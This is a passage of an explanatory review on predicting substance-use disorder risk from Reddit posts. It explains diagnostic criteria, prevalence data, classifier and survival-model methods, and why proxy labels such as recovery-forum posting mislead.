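# Predicting substance-abuse risk from social media posts: how such scores are built, how to check them, and whether counselors should use them

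## Substance use disorder, risk scores and forum posts: the background

A substance-use risk score is a number from a computer model, intended to estimate how likely a person is to have or develop a drug or alcohol problem. Some scores are based on questionnaires or medical records. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also tried to calculate them from social media posts, especially on Reddit, a large American website of discussion forums. Researchers are interested in these posts because most people with a drug problem get no treatment, and many people write at length about their drug use online under invented names.

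### Use, misuse and disorder

Substance use means taking a substance at all, from a glass of wine to heroin. Misuse means taking it in a harmful or unprescribed way. For prescription drugs, SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) has a workable definition, use "in any way not directed by a doctor". That takes in someone else's pills, and also one's own pills in larger amounts, more often or for longer than the doctor said. (SAMHSA is the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, the US federal agency that runs the country's main drug survey.)

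Clinicians in the United States diagnose substance use disorder with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, whose fifth edition appeared in 2013. They count how many of eleven signs a person has shown within the same twelve months. *What is Substance Use Disorder*, a plain-language guide from the University of California, San Francisco, sorts the signs into four groups. Hasin, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), who belonged to the manual's working group, explained in *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* how the group rearranged the older lists. The right-hand column below gives each sign's place before the change.

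| Group | Sign | Place in the previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired control | Using more, or for longer, than intended | Dependence |
| | Trying to cut down or stop and failing | Dependence |
| | Spending a lot of time using or recovering from use | Dependence |
| | Craving | Not listed |
| Social impairment | Neglecting duties at home, work or school | Abuse |
| | Carrying on despite trouble with friends or family | Abuse |
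| | Giving up activities that used to matter | Dependence |
| Risky use | Using in dangerous situations, such as driving | Abuse |
| | Carrying on despite harm to body or mind | Dependence |
| Pharmacological | Tolerance: needing more for the same effect | Dependence |
| | Withdrawal when the effects wear off | Dependence |

Two or three signs indicate a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one. The current text revision, DSM-5-TR, keeps the same threshold and grades, according to EBSCO's *DSM criteria for substance use disorders*. A successor is some way off. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) contains only proposals, and WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the association has set no strict timeline.

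None of the eleven signs is defined by a set amount of drug use. Someone who takes LSD, an illegal drug, at four festivals a year but shows none of the signs does not have a disorder. The diagnosis also depends on circumstances, and according to MSD Manuals' *Substance Use Disorders*, withdrawal after appropriate medical use does not count toward it. A patient coming off prescribed painkillers after surgery may therefore describe sweating and sleeplessness in much the same words as someone with an opioid use disorder, and any attempt to diagnose from text has to account for this.

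Until 2013 the manual had two diagnoses, "abuse" and "dependence". Abuse required at least one of four signs and dependence at least three of seven, and clinicians could diagnose abuse only in people without dependence. Hasin and colleagues list several problems with this system. Nearly half of all abuse cases rested on a single sign, most often use in dangerous situations. Clinicians tended to think of abuse as the milder condition, yet one of its signs was failure to meet major responsibilities, which is serious. People with two signs of dependence and none of abuse got no diagnosis. The working group reviewed statistical studies covering more than 200,000 participants and found that the signs of abuse and dependence were intermixed along a single scale of severity, so it merged the two lists. It also added craving and dropped legal trouble, which was rare among adults and fitted badly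 with the other signs.

The word "abuse" also carries stigma, as the University of Florida's *Substance Use Disorders vs. Substance Abuse and Dependence* mentions. Khan (2025), in *Substance Use Disorders*, a chapter of the Merck Manual for clinicians, prefers "substance use disorder" as the more accurate and more clearly defined term. If a model predicts "abuse", clinicians using the current diagnostic manual cannot confirm or rule out its prediction.

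### How many people have a disorder, and how many get treatment

In July 2026, SAMHSA (2026) published the results of its 2025 national survey of more than 60,000 people. The agency estimates that about 44.6 million people, or 15.3% of the population aged 12 and over, met the criteria for a substance use disorder in the preceding year. Of these, 25.7 million had an alcohol use disorder and 26.0 million had a drug use disorder, including 7.1 million who had both. Among those with a drug use disorder, 19.3 million had a marijuana use disorder. Opioid use disorder, the subject of much of the Reddit research, affected 4.0 million people, or 1.4% of the population.

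Of all the disorders, 54.1% were mild and 22.5% were severe, according to Addiction Policy Forum's *2025 National Survey Shows Declines in Substance Use Disorders*. Use is much more common than disorder. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) reports that 69.8 million people used an illicit drug in the past year. Since 26.0 million people had a drug use disorder, at least 43.8 million used drugs without having one. A score that in practice picks out drug users will therefore mostly pick out people with no drug use disorder.

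These estimates come from a survey in which SAMHSA applies the manual's criteria to what people report about themselves, without an interview by a clinician. The survey also leaves out people in jail, people in long-term hospitals, soldiers on active duty and homeless people outside shelters. Drug problems are probably more common in some of those groups than in the households surveyed.

SAMHSA estimates that 47.2 million people needed treatment in 2025 and that 7.6 million of them, 16.0%, got any. The rate was lowest among people aged 18 to 25, at 9.6%. According to the Addiction Policy Forum, the 47.2 million includes about 2.7 million people who were in treatment and no longer met the criteria for a disorder. Without them, roughly 4.9 million of the 44.6 million people with a current disorder got treatment, or about 11%. SAMHSA changed its treatment questions in 2024 and warns in its *2025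 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* against comparing the new figures with earlier years.

Close to 40 million people therefore went without treatment, which is the main reason researchers want new ways to find those at risk. The benefit of better detection depends on why people go untreated. Among untreated adults with a disorder, 94.5% (34.9 million) neither sought treatment nor thought they should get it. The other two million or so saw a need for treatment but did not get it. Their most common reason was that they thought they should handle the problem on their own (82.5%), and 68.4% were not ready to stop or cut back. A risk score might persuade some of the 34.9 million that they have a problem, but it might equally repeat something they have already heard and rejected.

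An app for counselors also reaches only people who already see one, but presumably a fair number of them are in weekly therapy for depression or anxiety while their drug use goes untreated. SAMHSA estimates that in 2025, 18.5 million adults had both a mental illness and a substance use disorder, and that about half of all adults with a mental illness got mental health treatment.

### Screening, diagnosis and prediction

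Screening is a quick check of many people, most of whom have reported no problem, to decide who should be assessed further. Many clinics screen with short questionnaires. Diagnosis is a clinician's judgment, after a thorough interview, that a person currently meets the criteria for a disorder. A prediction is about a future event, and it must specify both the event and the period, for example "will meet the criteria for opioid use disorder within twelve months".

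The evidence a score needs depends on whether it screens for a current condition or predicts a later one. To check a screening test, a researcher gives it to a group of people and has clinicians interview them at about the same time. To check a prediction, the researcher must first show that the people did not have the condition at the start, then follow them to see who develops it.

*Redditors in Recovery* (Lu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts which people in general drug forums will later post in forums for people trying to stop. Its example is a man the model rated as high-risk, who did post in a recovery forum 200 days after his first post. But he was already using heroin routinely when he started posting, and one of his first posts describes running out and "starting to get sick" before a night shift. A clinician reading that would have immediately suspected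 a disorder. The model predicted that he would seek help, which is useful but easy to confuse with predicting the onset of addiction.

Models can also estimate the number of cases in a population, which requires less accuracy about each person. SAMHSA does this for mental illness. Clinicians interviewed a sample of its survey respondents in 2023 and 2024, statisticians fitted a model to those interviews, and SAMHSA applied the model to every adult in the survey to estimate national totals. Errors in both directions largely cancel in a total, but not when a counselor scores a single client.

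### How a program turns posts into a score

A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into groups from examples marked with the right answer, called a label. Suppose a researcher has collected the posts of 400 people and knows which half of them later wrote in a recovery forum. Each person's label is whether they later wrote there. The program turns each person's posts into numbers, in the simplest case by counting words. It then gives every word a weight, computes a score for each person, and compares the score with the label. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process many times, until the weights settle.

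Suppose they settle at +1.2 for each mention of "withdrawal" and −0.8 for each mention of "festival", with a starting value of −1.5. A person who mentions withdrawal twice gets −1.5 + 2.4 = 0.9. A standard formula squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−0.9) ≈ 0.71

Someone who mentions a festival once and never mentions withdrawal has a sum of −2.3 and a score of about 0.09. Real models use hundreds of features or more, and many replace word counts with long lists of numbers that capture some of the context, but they learn from labels in the same way.

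The program learns any pattern that separates the two groups, whether or not it has to do with addiction. In Lu and colleagues' data, the words typical of people who later moved to recovery forums included "quit", "clean" and "suboxone", the brand name of a medication for opioid addiction, which suggests that some of them were already trying to stop while they still posted in the general forums. A program can also learn patterns that appear in its examples only by chance, so researchers leave some people out of the training data and test the finished model on them alone. A score of 0.71 means that 71 in 100 people with that score will have the outcome only if the model is well calibrated, and somebody has to check that.

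### Measuring accuracy with ten people

Take ten people whose scores are known and whom a clinician has interviewed. Two have a disorder.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Disorder | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 2 in 10, or 20%. Suppose the counselor flags everyone who scores above 0.5, which means persons 1, 2 and 3.

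- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the outcome whom the score flags. It caught person 1 and missed person 5, so 1 of 2, or 50%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the outcome whom the score leaves alone. That is 6 of 8, or 75%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. That is 1 of 3, or 33%.

Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, matters most directly to counselors because they meet the flagged people and have to decide what to say. It depends on the base rate as well as on the score. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a rarer outcome means a larger share of flags are false alarms.

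All of these figures depend on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 identifies both people with a disorder but also flags three without one, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 63%. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a single cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. Person 1 scores higher than all eight people without a disorder and person 5 scores higher than five of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81.

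That is less impressive than it sounds, because at the first cut-off the same score missed half the cases and was wrong about two of the three people it flagged. Plain accuracy is even more misleading. With the cut-off at 0.5, the score was right about seven people in ten, but flagging nobody would have been right about eight.

### Why Reddit

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, each on one topic, with names that begin with r/. Anyone can start a thread with a post, and others comment on it and vote it up or down. Anyone can read most subreddits. Usernames normally have no link to users' real identities unless users reveal them. The site had more than 57 million daily users in 2021. Its drug forums include r/Drugs and r/Opiates, for general discussion, and r/OpiatesRecovery and r/RedditorsInRecovery, for people who are trying to stop. Lu and colleagues found that the number of people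 posting in r/Opiates grew by 464% between 2012 and 2017. They also observed that people who start threads in these forums usually write about their own drug use, while commenters mostly answer or encourage them.

Chi and Chen (2023), in *Investigating Substance Use via Reddit*, reviewed 60 studies that used Reddit to study drugs, alcohol or tobacco, and recorded why the researchers chose it. The most common reason, given in 26 studies (43%), was anonymity, on the grounds that people speak more frankly about a stigmatized subject when nobody knows who they are. The survey figures give this some support, since 41.4% of those with an unmet need for treatment worried about what people would think or say. The next most common reasons were Reddit's popularity (24 studies, 40%), free and open access to discussions (22), the grouping of people by topic (20) and first-hand accounts (20). Fewer researchers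 mentioned the size of the data sets (13), the ease of collecting posts through Reddit's public data interface (9), the length of posts, which can run to 40,000 characters (6), and the votes (5).

These are good reasons for studying how people talk about drugs, as most of the researchers did. Of the 60 studies, 52 looked for trends and patterns in discussion, and only one tested a health intervention delivered through Reddit. None of the nine reasons is that people on Reddit resemble the clients of a counseling service. Anonymity helps people to be candid, but it also keeps researchers from finding out whether a given writer ever met the criteria for a disorder.

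Lu and colleagues nevertheless ended their paper by proposing an app that would estimate a person's "propensity for drug abuse" from their Reddit posts. Reddit users could use it themselves, and counselors and psychologists could use it when advising patients. Can anyone build such a score well enough, and check it thoroughly enough, that a counselor should use it with a client?

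## How a score is built from posts: the 2019 Reddit study and its successors

Lu and colleagues took their data from Pushshift, an archive that let researchers download Reddit posts in bulk. They collected 309,528 posts, not including comments, written by 125,194 users in four forums between January 2012 and May 2018. They call r/Drugs and r/Opiates "casual" forums and r/OpiatesRecovery and r/RedditorsInRecovery "recovery" forums. Users averaged about two and a half posts each, so many wrote too little to score, and the first of the study's two models included only 440 users.

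### The two groups

The first model is a classifier that uses a person's first six months of posts to predict whether that person will post in a recovery forum during the following twelve months. To train it, Lu and colleagues looked for users who had written at least three posts and had kept to the casual forums for their first six months. They found 220 who then posted in a recovery forum within the year (movers) and 2,836 who kept to the casual forums for at least 18 months (stayers). They kept a random sample of 220 stayers.

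Researchers often balance groups like this because otherwise a program could be right 93% of the time by predicting that everyone stays. But the program then learns from a sample in which half of the drug-forum users move, when about 7% of these users did. Its accuracy on that sample therefore does not carry over to ordinary users.

Lu and colleagues trained the program on 352 of the 440 people and kept the other 88 for the test.

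### Turning six months of posts into numbers

Each person's posts became several sets of numbers. The first came from Doc2Vec, a program that gives every text a list of numbers (100 of them here) and places texts with similar wording close together. The individual numbers have no names or plain meanings. Lu and colleagues averaged the lists over all of a person's posts:

user vector = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

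Here d₁ to dₙ are the lists for that person's n posts. Averaging them discards the order of the posts. Someone who wrote about festivals in January and withdrawal in June gets the same vector as someone who did the reverse, though a counselor would treat the two differently. Lu and colleagues left the order of posts to future work.

The second set was 93 measures from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that sorts words into categories such as family, money or anger and reports how much of a text falls into each. Movers used fewer leisure words than stayers (0.7% of their words versus 1.1%) and swore a little more. They also used fewer anxiety words (0.26% versus 0.37%), the opposite of what most clinicians would guess.

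The third was a list of keywords, which they chose with the odds ratio, a standard measure of how strongly two things go together. For a given word, count four kinds of post: movers' posts with the word (a) and without it (b), and stayers' posts with the word (c) and without it (d). Then:

odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d) = (a × d) / (b × c)

Suppose "suboxone" appears in 60 of 1,000 posts by movers and 20 of 1,000 posts by stayers. The ratio is (60 × 980) / (20 × 940), or about 3.1. A ratio of 1 would mean the word is equally common in both groups. Lu and colleagues kept a word for one group if its ratio for that group was above 2 and differed by more than 2 from its ratio for the other group. With only two groups, the second ratio is 1 divided by the first, so a word needs a ratio above about 2.4 to be kept.

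Movers' words included "addiction", "anymore", "oxy" and "bupe" (buprenorphine, an opioid medication). Stayers' words included "lsd", "trip", "music" and "friends", along with "100", "ended" and "completely", which look like chance results. The formula counts posts rather than users, so one person who posts often can put a word on the list. A rare word can also score as high as a common one, for example if it occurs in three posts by one group and one by the other.

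The fourth set was each drug's share of all the drug mentions in a person's posts, including brand names and street names. On average, heroin made up 27% of movers' mentions and 22% of stayers', and oxycodone made up 22% and 14%. LSD's share was lower among movers, at 11% compared with 18% among stayers. A share does not measure how many times a person mentioned a drug, so someone who mentions heroin once and no other drug has a heroin share of 100%.

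Lu and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test to decide which drugs and word categories to keep. The test checks whether one group's values tend to rank higher than the other's by more than chance. They do not state whether they ran it on the training users alone. If they included the 88 test users, the reported result on those users is somewhat inflated.

The study's table of selected features also lists the number of posts in the first six months, with a median of 2 for movers and 7 for stayers. If the model used that count, as the table suggests, it could distinguish many movers from stayers by how few posts they had written.

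### The random forest

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, for instance whether heroin makes up more than 30% of a person's drug mentions, and then whether the person writes "quit". A single tree easily fits the people it was trained on too closely. Each tree in the forest is trained on a different random draw of the training users and usually considers only a random selection of the inputs at each question. The trees then make different errors, some of which cancel out when the forest averages their predictions, as Swailum (2025) explains in *Automated Detection of Substance Use through Social Mining*, a University of Ottawa doctoral thesis.

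Lu and colleagues chose 170 trees after trying various settings with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the training users into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They then ran the forest on the 88 people they had kept back. The F1 score in the last column combines positive predictive value and sensitivity in one number from 0 to 1.

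| Inputs | Correct, out of 88 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word categories | 58 | 65.9% | 0.659 |
| Document vectors | 61 | 69.3% | 0.682 |
| Document vectors, drug shares, keywords | 63 | 71.6% | 0.725 |
| Word categories, drug shares, keywords | 65 | 73.9% | 0.736 |
| All of these | 66 | 75.0% | 0.750 |

Guessing would classify about 44 people correctly. The main improvement, from 69.3% to 75.0%, amounts to five more people classified correctly. Adding document vectors, the hardest input to explain to a client, to word categories, drug shares and keywords produced only one more correct answer. A difference of one person is too small a basis for choosing between methods, but someone building a similar score could reasonably start with the inputs a counselor can read.

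### The survival model

The second model estimates how soon a person is likely to post in a recovery forum. It is a Cox regression, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. In this method's terms, a user "survives" a given period by not posting in a recovery forum and "fails" by posting in one, even though the post may be a request for help.

The model starts from a baseline rate at which people move on each day, the same for everybody, and multiplies it by a number that depends on the person's inputs:

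rateᵢ(t) = baseline(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the person's inputs, such as the heroin share, and the β's are weights that the program learns. A positive weight means that more of the input goes with an earlier move. The chance of lasting to day t without a recovery post follows from the same number:

Sᵢ(t) = S₀(t)^m, where m = e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

If someone at the baseline has a 95% chance of lasting a year, a user whose multiplier m is 4 has a chance of 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The model assumes that the multiplier stays constant, so this user's rate is four times the baseline in the tenth month as well as in the first week.

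To find the weights, the program goes through each day on which somebody moved and compares that person with everyone who had not yet moved. It looks for weights that make the mover's rate a large share of the group's total. The baseline cancels out of this comparison, so the program doesn't need it to find the weights. Statisticians call people who never moved during the study censored, because nobody knows what they did later. These people still count in the comparisons for as long as the researchers observed them.

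For this model, Lu and colleagues used 2,367 people with at least ten posts each, of whom 165 (7%) posted in a recovery forum within their first twelve months. They measured the model's performance with the concordance index, which is closely related to the AUC. Among pairs of people in which it is clear who posted in a recovery forum first, the index is the share in which the model gave that person the higher risk. For example, suppose Ana first posts there on day 50, Ben on day 200 and Cal not within the year, and the model ranks Ana riskiest, then Cal, then Ben. The model orders Ana correctly against both Ben and Cal but gets Ben and Cal wrong, so the index is 2/3. The index excludes pairs in which neither person posts in a recovery forum.

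The best version, which used drug shares, keywords and word categories, reached about 0.82 on the test set. Document vectors alone reached 0.790, and combining them with everything else gave 0.788, so here too they added little. The share of heroin mentions alone reached 0.748. Much of the model's ranking ability therefore comes from information a counselor could get by asking which drug a client talks about most.

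The counts in the table of survival results cannot all be right. Lu and colleagues list 1,775 training users, 1,665 of them censored, and 592 test users, 352 of them censored. That leaves 110 movers in the training set and 240 in the test set, or 350 in all, not the 165 given in the text. The same caption then describes a test set of 45 movers and 592 censored users, which makes 637 people. If 110 of the 165 movers were in the training set, the test set should have had 55 movers and 537 censored users. The 352 may have been carried over from the classifier, whose training set had exactly that many people. Whether the test set had 45 movers or 55, the index is a rough estimate because it rests on so few.

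Lu and colleagues also averaged the predictions by the drug each user mentioned most. Users who mainly mentioned ecstasy or LSD had a predicted 98% or 99% chance of going a year without a recovery post. The figure was 82% for fentanyl, 77% for oxycodone, and 50% for heroin. Buprenorphine had the lowest figure, also about 50%. It is the active drug in Suboxone, so people who write mostly about it may already be in treatment. Lu and colleagues instead read the figure as a possible argument for stricter legal control of the drug. A counselor who took the score at face value would worry more about a client in treatment than about one who mainly mentions fentanyl.

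The conference version of the paper, *Investigate Transitions into Drug Addiction through Text Mining of Reddit Data* (2019), has the same classifier results and survival set-up. Lu, Sridhar and colleagues conclude there that their models give the "propensity of a user to become a drug addiction victim", though both models estimate the chance that a user will post in one of two forums.

### What newer language models change

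Word counts don't capture context, so "clean" counts the same in "clean needles" and "six months clean". BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, handles context better because it uses the words on both sides of each word. Google trained it by hiding 15% of the words in a huge collection of text and having it guess them. Other researchers can then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a few thousand labeled examples of their own.

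Ahmad, Orji and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Risk Assessment of Opioid Use*, fine-tuned a version of BERT for biomedical text on 4,739 Reddit posts that three master's students had marked as high or low risk. The model reached an F1 score of 0.99, and did so again when the team trained it on posts from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on posts from 2024. The task was probably easy, since an older method, decision trees using word statistics, scored 0.97. The students were told to mark a post as high risk if the writer took heroin, fentanyl or oxycodone, and as low risk if the post was about ibuprofen or paracetamol, and a program can learn most of that distinction from a list of drug names.

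With large language models, such as the GPT series, a researcher can describe the task in ordinary words and give few or no examples. These models help most with slang. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Twitter posts. In one month's sample, 5,895 posts contained the word "smack" and only 28 were about opioids. A filter that accepted every such post had an F1 score of 0.009, while the four models scored between 0.540 and 0.862. The researchers also replaced the slang with names of Pokémon characters, to imitate terms too new for any model to know. When a model labeled one of these altered posts opioid-related, it was right 98% of the time on average, but it found only 59% of the opioid posts.

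This would repair one weakness in the 2019 method, which depended on a list of drug names that Lu and colleagues knew to be incomplete. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a toxicologist mark drugs, doses and effects in Reddit posts for *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform*. A fine-tuned biomedical BERT found the drug names with an F1 score of 0.843, higher than the newer large models they tried, and GPT-4 found only 41% of the effects that people described. Extracting doses and effects from posts is still difficult.

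Some researchers use a large language model to produce the inputs for a simpler program, which makes the final decision. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions, Context, and Substance Use in Adolescents*, had GPT-4 tag 38,950 posts from r/teenagers with an emotion and with any influence of family, friends or school. Decision trees then used the tags to tell posts about drugs or alcohol from other posts, with 67% accuracy. Drug posts made up 54% of the collection, so always answering "drugs" would have been 54% accurate. A person can check the tags against the post, which nobody can do with a document vector.

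### Judging a post or judging a person

Nearly all of these newer studies use post-level models, which classify single posts, for example by whether they mention an opioid. A client's score has to come from a person-level model, which predicts something about the writer, such as whether she will relapse. The 2019 models are person-level, despite their faults. A figure such as 0.99 from a post-level study is no evidence that anyone can build a person-level score.

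People write about drugs for many reasons. For *Monitoring Opioid-Related Social Media Chatter Using Natural Language Processing*, Ahmad and colleagues had annotators sort 5,045 opioid posts by hand. The writer described their own misuse in 37% of the posts and somebody else's in 27%, while 28% gave information and 8% were unrelated. Even a post about the writer can mislead. One of the paper's examples of a high-risk post is by someone who tried heroin, hated it and swore never to touch it again. Ahmad and colleagues nevertheless present such methods as a way to "identify individuals at risk", though they acknowledge that their method ignores a user's history and that nobody has tested it in a clinic.

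Classifying a person from the labels on their posts also compounds the errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, and an app flags a client as soon as any one post is flagged. For a client with 50 harmless posts, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With a 5% error rate per post, it is 92%. The true figures would be lower because errors cluster, since someone who jokes about heroin once will probably do it again. Developers would still need a rule for combining posts and would have to test it on people.

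A "user-level" result may still rest on very few posts per user. Swailum reports an F1 score of 89% for GPT-4o at detecting substance users, and suggests that parents or doctors could use such a system to watch for early signs. But the test users came from a collection of 9,724 posts by 8,876 people, about one post each, so the test shows whether the model can interpret a single post but not whether it can assess months of someone's writing.

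Chi, Chen and Thaker (2025), in *Self-Disclosure and Social Support in a Web-Based Opioid Recovery Community*, classified 32,810 posts from r/OpiatesRecovery one at a time and did not analyze individual users. Yu, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Language, Social Support, and Recovery-Stage Transitions in Opioid Use Disorder on Reddit*, used the same posts to follow 2,936 people from one post to the next. They first trained a model to sort each post into a stage, from active addiction to more than five years without opioids. It did this fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.89. They then used other models to predict, from one post, whether the same person's next post would show progress, a setback or no change.

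Predicting changes was much harder. The best model, a fine-tuned relative of BERT called RoBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.59, against 0.44 for always answering "no change". Both were 59% accurate. RoBERTa did catch some of the changes, including 36% of the setbacks, but only 30% of its setback predictions were right. Two large language models did worse than always answering "no change". Both were small open models from 2024 that the team did not fine-tune, so their results are little evidence of how stronger models would do. Yu and colleagues consider the patterns they found "insufficient for individual-level clinical prediction".

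Person-level models predate the 2019 Reddit study. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a 2015 model by MacLean and colleagues that used data on each member of an addiction forum, Forum 77, to classify them as using, withdrawing or recovering. Its labels, like those of Yu and colleagues, came from the forum being studied. Hassanpour and colleagues, whose 2019 study Swailum summarizes, instead got their labels by surveying 2,287 Instagram users about their substance use. They tried to predict the answers from the users' posts, about 180 per person on average. The AUC for risky drinking was 0.65. For tobacco, prescription drugs and illegal drugs, the model was not statistically significantly better than a simple baseline.

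Carpenter and colleagues, whose models interpret slang well, argue that no text analysis can accurately detect whether an individual uses opioids, because anything a person posts may be false. That argument would also rule out questionnaires, which people can answer falsely too. The Instagram result is a better reason for doubt, because the researchers had both posts and survey answers, and the posts were still little help in predicting the answers.

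## Choosing the outcome: forum activity as a stand-in for addiction

The builder of a model must first decide what it should predict. For the app that Lu and colleagues proposed, the natural choice would be a clinician's diagnosis, but clinicians can't interview 125,000 anonymous Reddit users. Builders therefore use a proxy label, something easy to observe that stands in for the outcome. For drug problems, this could be the forums a person posts in, experts' judgments of the posts, people's own statements about their drug use, survey answers or clinical records.

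### How an accurate model can predict the wrong thing

A well-documented example of a misleading proxy label comes from general medicine. Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that such software often uses a patient's predicted cost as a substitute for how much care the patient needs. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of these programs and found that it selected Black patients less often than white patients who were just as sick. Black patients had less access to care, so their bills were lower, which lowered their risk scores.

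The software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so a developer who compared its predictions with the bills would have found nothing wrong. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites an estimate by Obermeyer and colleagues that closing the gap, so that equally sick patients had the same chance of extra help, would raise the share of Black patients among those getting it from 17.7% to 46.5%. They studied a single algorithm at one academic medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, and the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

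A proxy misleads when it depends on both the outcome and something else that varies from person to person. Medical spending, for example, depends on access to care as well as illness. Similarly, whether someone posts in a recovery forum depends on whether they have a drug problem and whether they want to ask strangers for help with it.

### A first post in a recovery forum

Lu and colleagues counted a person as a mover from the day they first posted in r/OpiatesRecovery or r/RedditorsInRecovery. This label is easy to collect, comes with a date, and is usually informative. *Does Social Support Expressed in Post Titles Elicit Comments* (2020) quotes the members of r/OpiatesRecovery describing themselves as "dedicated to helping each other kick the habit". In *Self-Disclosure and Social Support in a Web-Based Opioid Recovery Community*, Chi, Chen and Thaker found that 22.0% of the forum's posts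 came from people still using opioids and 27.7% from people who had stopped less than a month before. Only 1.8% came from people more than five years into recovery, and 30.4% gave no clear indication.

Some people who post there have no drug problem themselves. Yu and colleagues say the forum also serves people supporting a loved one. But according to the review *The Use of Natural Language Processing Methods in Reddit*, most of the studies it covers assume that people who post in opioid forums use opioids.

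A larger error comes from people who have a drug problem but never post in a recovery forum, because they are counted among the stayers. Suppose 1,000 people post in a general drug forum and 300 of them have a disorder. Within a year, 60 of the 300 post in a recovery forum, and so do 10 people without a disorder, such as a worried sister and a nurse. If a program predicted every forum label correctly, a researcher who tested it only against those labels would report 100% accuracy. The program would flag 70 people, 60 of whom have a disorder, so its positive predictive value for the disorder would be 86%. But it would miss the other 240 people with a disorder, so its sensitivity would be 60/300, or 20%.

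Nobody knows the real proportions, but 20% is plausible. In SAMHSA's survey, most untreated adults with a disorder did not think they should get treatment, so they have little reason to join a recovery forum. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their general forums also contain posts about abuse, since no rule forbids them. Heroin made up 22% of the stayers' drug mentions, so they were hardly all occasional ecstasy users.

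The label also affects what the model learns. A client who writes that he loves heroin and has no plans to give it up uses none of the movers' typical words, such as "quit", "clean" and "suboxone". If he later begins to worry and writes about quitting, his score could go up as his prospects improve.

The result for buprenorphine shows where this leads. Lu and colleagues treated the average predictions for each drug as an approximation of how addictive the drug is, and buprenorphine came out slightly worse than heroin, with a 0.498 chance of a year without a recovery post against 0.502. (Half of the 440 people behind these averages were movers by design, so the chances would be higher among ordinary users.)

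Many people write about buprenorphine, or Suboxone, because they are in treatment or considering it. Basak, Sharif and colleagues (2025), in *Information Needs for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment Using Buprenorphine Product*, analyzed Suboxone posts on Reddit to learn what people want to know about treatment. Some people do misuse the drug, but a count of mentions cannot separate a patient's question about dosage from a report of getting high. Someone who starts buprenorphine has often already decided to give up other opioids, so a recovery forum is a likely next step. A score built to predict recovery-forum activity could therefore count mentions of buprenorphine as a sign of addiction risk when they often come from people seeking treatment for an existing addiction.

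The United States sorts controlled drugs into five schedules by their potential for dependence and their accepted medical use. Lu and colleagues suggested that their results might justify a less strict schedule for LSD, ecstasy and marijuana and a stricter one for buprenorphine, oxycodone and cocaine. For LSD and ecstasy, they could also cite a British ranking of drug harms by Nutt and colleagues. For buprenorphine they had only the forum label, and a stricter schedule would probably make the treatment harder to get.

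The timing of the label is also misleading. In the survival model, the man in their case study counted as surviving while he was routinely using heroin and smoking fentanyl from patches. He "failed" on the day he first posted in r/OpiatesRecovery, when he was already past the physical withdrawal and wanted to stop for the sake of his wife and son.

The same label would suit a tool for identifying clients who are getting ready to accept help, since a later recovery post is reasonable evidence of that and a counselor may well want to know it. Lu and colleagues list the use of forums as proxies among their limitations and say that they cannot diagnose addiction from their analysis. Their proposed app would nevertheless report a "propensity for drug abuse", which the label does not measure.

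### Grading forums by risk

In *Examining the Gateway Hypothesis and Mapping Substance Use Pathways on Social Media*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) graded drug forums by risk and recorded when people moved from one grade to another. This label does not depend on people asking for help. They aimed partly to test the gateway hypothesis, the idea that people progress from less dangerous drugs, such as cannabis, to more dangerous ones.

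The team used 152 drug-related keywords to find 73 forums, where about 1.4 million people had posted between December 2015 and December 2019. Two coders read the first 25 posts and their comments in each forum and graded it from 0 (no risk) to 4 (highest risk). They considered the danger of overdose and dependence and the ways people take the drug. They agreed on 96% of the initial grades, and a third coder settled the rest. The team then dropped the only forum at level 0, seven forums that covered a mixture of drugs, and everyone with less than a year of activity. That left 65 forums and 133,220 users.

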